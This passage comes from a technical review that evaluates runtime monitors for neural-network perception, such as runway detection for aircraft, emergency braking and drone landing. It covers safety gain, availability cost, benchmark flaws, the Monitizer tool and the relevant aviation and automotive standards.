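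These figures need a baseline, because a monitor that rejects images at random also catches some errors. One of the team's own experiments shows why. They altered the brightness of CIFAR-10 test images and ran two monitors that used the same algorithm on different data. One read a layer of the classifier, and the other read a separate autoencoder. The classifier-based monitor had a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154, so it rejected 22.8% of the images. The network was wrong on 32.5% of them. Random rejection of the same number would have caught

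$$0.228 \times 0.325 \approx 0.074,$$

exactly as much. The autoencoder-based monitor rejected 48.8% of the images and caught 0.184, against 0.158 for random rejection. It had twice the availability cost but was the only one of the two whose alarms carried any information about errors.

### One frame or the whole journey

Guerin and colleagues also tested how the choice of scores affects how a monitor is rated. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with an automatic emergency brake. The monitor checked the contrast of the image and whether detections appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. Any alarm stopped the car. The team ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

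In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone in a city. The network labelled the ground as road, building, vegetation and so on, and the monitor checked each candidate zone again at full resolution.

| Test | What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Pedestrian | Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
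| Drone landing | Unsafe candidate zones | 0.805 | 0.195 | not measured |
| Drone landing | Safety of the zone chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not measured |

On individual frames, the pedestrian monitor seemed to remove three quarters of the danger with little downside. Over whole journeys, it prevented only half of the collisions (about 4 of 8) and reduced the car's driving time by 80%. The reduction was this large partly because the simulated car stopped instantly after an alarm and never set off again. A real car could resume driving, but it would still brake repeatedly and unnecessarily.

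In the landing test, false alarms made the drone less safe as well as less useful. If the monitor rejects the only good landing zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. In any system without a safe default, false alarms can reduce safety, not just availability as is usually assumed.

Few studies measure how a monitor affects the whole system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a monitor based on fuzzy logic and also treats needless interventions as a loss of availability.

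### The runway study: ordinary images

Dario and colleagues used the simple version of the three measures to test monitors for their runway detector. The images come from LARD, a public landing dataset with synthetic pictures made in Google Earth Studio and some real footage. The team trained and tested only on synthetic pictures, so the results do not show how the monitors would handle images from a real camera.

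The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small model suited to real-time use, which they trained for 20 further rounds on the runway images. They discarded detections with a confidence below 0.695. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it. On the 2,212 test images, the detector had a precision of 0.869, a recall of 0.781 and an error rate of 20.2%. (The last two figures do not quite fit together. Each image contains one runway, so a recall of 0.781 implies an error in at least 21.9% of images. The team may have computed the recall at a different confidence threshold.)

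The three monitors were the position and attitude check for the ODD, the check of four image properties for OOD inputs, and the box monitor for inputs out of model scope (OMS). The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published figures, give the error rate among accepted images and the safety gain that would have been achieved by rejecting as many images at random as the monitors rejected.

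| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% | 0.041 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% | 0.039 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% | 0.021 |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% | 0.070 |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% | 0.056 |
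| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% | 0.082 |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, because the safety gain of a combination is nearly the sum of the individual gains. Together they caught about half of the errors. That sounds better than it is. The three monitors rejected $0.097 + 0.311 = 40.8\%$ of all images, and rejecting 40.8% at random would have caught

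$$0.408 \times 0.202 \approx 0.082.$$

Among the images that remained, the error rate was

$$\frac{0.105}{1 - 0.408} \approx 17.7\%,$$

only slightly below the 20.2% without monitors. The near-additive gains are also weak evidence of complementarity, since several random monitors that each reject a modest share of images would show much the same pattern.

The box monitor caught almost twice as many errors as chance would, while the other two monitors barely beat chance. Used alone, it lowered the error rate among accepted images to 18.1% and reduced availability by only about a fifth as much as all three together. Adding the image check to the other two did not lower the error rate among accepted images any further.

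The fairest measure depends on what happens after an alarm. If the aircraft can wait for the next image, the measure to use is the total number of errors that get through, which the three monitors halve. The 17.7% figure is the relevant one for deciding how far the pilot or autopilot should rely on an accepted answer.

The availability cost is also somewhat unfair to the ODD check, because it counts rejected images from outside the approach cone whenever the network was right about them, even though the system was never meant to handle such images. Among only the images inside the cone, the detector was wrong on 19.6%. The other two monitors together caught about a third of these errors but also rejected nearly a quarter of the correct answers, which is still a high rate.

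### The runway study: corrupted images

In a second experiment, the team applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three levels of severity. They tested only the OOD and OMS monitors, because the ODD check does not use the image. The table shows the lightest and heaviest levels.

| Corruption and level | Errors without a monitor | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | OMS: safety gain | OMS: availability cost |
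|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 0.281 | 0.238 | 0.572 | 0.066 | 0.085 |
| Brightness 3 | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Defocus blur 1 | 0.246 | 0.073 | 0.267 | 0.055 | 0.082 |
| Defocus blur 3 | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.384 | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| Fog 1 | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Fog 3 | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Frosted blur 1 | 0.272 | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.092 |
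| Frosted blur 3 | 0.407 | 0.284 | 0.433 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| Gaussian noise 1 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Gaussian noise 3 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

Safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of images that a monitor rejects. For the OOD monitor, the sum is 1 under the heaviest brightness and under the two heavier levels of both defocus blur and noise. Its residual hazard is zero in these five tests only because it rejected every image. Under the lightest noise, it accepted about one image in 500, although the detector was right on 68% of the images in that test.

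Frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, had the opposite effect. At the middle level, the detector's error rate rose to 38.6%, almost twice the normal rate. The OOD monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, about as many as without corruption, and caught fewer errors than rejecting images at random would have. This blur apparently leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges within their usual limits until it is severe.

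Under heavy noise, the box monitor rejected 13.2% of the images and caught 0.047, whereas random rejection would have caught 0.108. A wrong answer was therefore less likely to cause an alarm than a correct one, probably because heavy noise often kept the detector from finding any runway, which left the monitor nothing to check.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability achieved with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical use. They regard the loss of availability as a major open problem for all three kinds of monitor, and expect to validate their framework fully only once each kind performs well.

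### Benchmarks that are too easy or too familiar

Results also depend on the test images. Many studies test a monitor with a single unrelated dataset, such as pictures of clothing for a network that classifies digits. According to *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), most work on OOD detection uses small datasets that look very different from the training data, which makes the detectors appear better than they are. ImageNet-O, a widely used test set, is harder, but its images were chosen to fool one network, ResNet-50, so results on it may not carry over to other networks. The same paper proposes a way to generate tests at several levels of difficulty.

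Studies also use different datasets. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who maintain a shared set of tests called OpenOOD, found no consistent pattern in these choices, so readers often cannot compare published scores directly.

A more serious fault is tuning a monitor on the test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) describes leaks of information about the OOD test data into the method as pervasive. Some researchers train on these data, and others use them to choose settings. The original version of ODIN is one example.

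Tuning a monitor on test data inflates its score in two ways. First, some settings score well by luck. If an engineer tries 20 settings that all give random answers on a balanced test of 200 images, the best will typically score about 57% instead of 50%. Using more images reduces this effect. Second, the engineer already knows what kind of unfamiliar image will appear. Olber's team avoided this second problem by tuning and testing on different collections.

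### Wrong labels in object detection

Tests for object detectors have a further problem, because one photograph can contain several objects. The usual benchmark assumes that its OOD images contain no objects from the classes the detector was trained on. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found people in these images, some of them unlabelled, although "person" was one of those classes. He et al. had already found the same fault in about 13% of the detected objects.

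Errors of this size can hide the differences between good monitors. Suppose a perfect monitor gives every truly unknown object a higher suspicion score than any known one. If 13% of the supposedly unknown objects are really known, its AUROC is

$$0.87 \times 1 + 0.13 \times 0.5 = 0.935.$$

Its FPR95 is about 12% because it correctly accepts 95% of the mislabelled objects. Another monitor could achieve a lower FPR95 only by learning the benchmark's labelling errors.

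The benchmark also leaves out objects that the detector misses. In one of the OOD sets, 59% of the images produced no detection above the threshold, so the published scores were computed from only about 40% of the images. Suppose each of 100 images shows a deer on the road, and the detector reports something in 41 of them. A monitor that rejects all 41 reports gets a perfect score, even though the detector missed the other 59 deer. AUROC and FPR95 come from image classification, where every image produces an answer, so neither can reveal these misses. *FindMeIfYouCan* therefore argues for metrics that check whether the system located the unknown objects.

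Whether an ignored deer counts as a failure depends on the task. If the aim is only to prevent false reports of pedestrians, reporting nothing was correct. That was the aim of the extra training He and colleagues gave their detector. The follow-up journal version, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), again addresses the benchmark and the detector together. It extends the extra training from YOLO to Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector.

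### Monitizer

Several of these faults arise because researchers set up each comparison by hand. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a free tool that tunes monitors and compares them under the same conditions. The tool comes with 19 monitors, 9 datasets and 15 trained networks, and users can add their own.

The user supplies a network and a set of familiar data, and can also choose a monitor and state a goal, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of the familiar ones. The program tries different settings at random, on a grid or by following the gradient of the goal. When the goal involves a kind of OOD image, it scores each setting on validation images that are separate from the test images. It then reports how well the tuned monitor detects each kind of OOD image. If the user wants to detect several kinds at once, the program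 shows how improving detection of one kind worsens detection of another.

Monitizer creates some OOD images by altering familiar ones, for example with noise, blur or rotation. It takes others from existing collections, which it divides into unknown objects in a familiar setting (Japanese characters for a network that recognizes digits), known objects in a new setting (house numbers in street photographs) and entirely different content.

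Azeem and colleagues report separate results because an average would hide large differences. The table shows the AUROC, multiplied by 100, for four monitors on a digit network. GradNorm is a score based on the network's gradients, and max-logit is the largest logit.

| OOD images | GradNorm | Mahalanobis | Energy | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 89 | 66 | 65 | 35 |
| Higher contrast | 20 | 49 | 41 | 59 |
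| Inverted colours | 0 | 100 | 21 | 79 |
| Rotation | 79 | 67 | 61 | 39 |
| Japanese characters | 84 | 97 | 82 | 18 |

GradNorm was the best monitor on noise but among the worst on inverted colours, where it ranked every altered digit as more familiar than any normal one. An engineer who compared the monitors only on noise would have chosen GradNorm, which fails completely on inverted colours.

However, some of the differences between monitors are probably artificial. The energy score depends mostly on the largest logit, so monitors using either one should rank images almost identically. Instead, their results add up to 100 in every row, as would happen if one score had been interpreted in the wrong direction. The main conclusion still stands because it rests on the variation within each column, which such an error would not affect.

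The tool can also calculate how far chance might have affected a result. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on $n$ inputs, it gives the interval

$$\hat p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat p (1 - \hat p)}{n}}.$$

The runway detector's error rate of 20.2% on 2,212 images has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the images are independent, but the test has an average of 28 images of each runway, so the real uncertainty is larger.

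Monitizer removes the temptation to tune on test data, but it does not settle the dispute over what counts as a correct alarm. Its evaluation mainly counts detected OOD images. Its "wrong prediction" category contains images altered by an adversarial attack, whether or not the attack misled the network. An engineer who wants a monitor to catch the network's errors has to define a goal that counts them.

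### Aviation and automotive guidance

In aviation, guidance from the regulator EASA starts from the ODD. The conditions that define an ODD in its 2024 concept paper, as Dario and colleagues quote it, include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. A monitor that checks only position and attitude therefore covers only part of what engineers must specify. LARD also provides an estimated time of day, which the runway monitor did not use. Dario and colleagues also list EASA among the authorities that emphasise the need to detect OOD inputs.

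Car manufacturers work with several standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues leave hardware faults to this standard. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't capable enough, for example when a working camera and a correctly installed network miss a pedestrian. Perception monitors mainly address this kind of hazard. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

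In both industries, the manufacturer has to support its safety claims with evidence. The most common way to do this is with a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in its specified environment. Engineers derive requirements for each component from the hazards it could contribute to. A pedestrian detector's monitor would therefore need a limit on missed pedestrians, and an AUROC on a public benchmark cannot show that the monitor meets that limit.

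Hodge and colleagues also want the safety case to cover the years after approval. The monitor has to record signs that its assumptions no longer hold. The manufacturer needs a plan for what the system does immediately after an alert, how engineers assess the alert's effect on the safety case and how they correct the cause.
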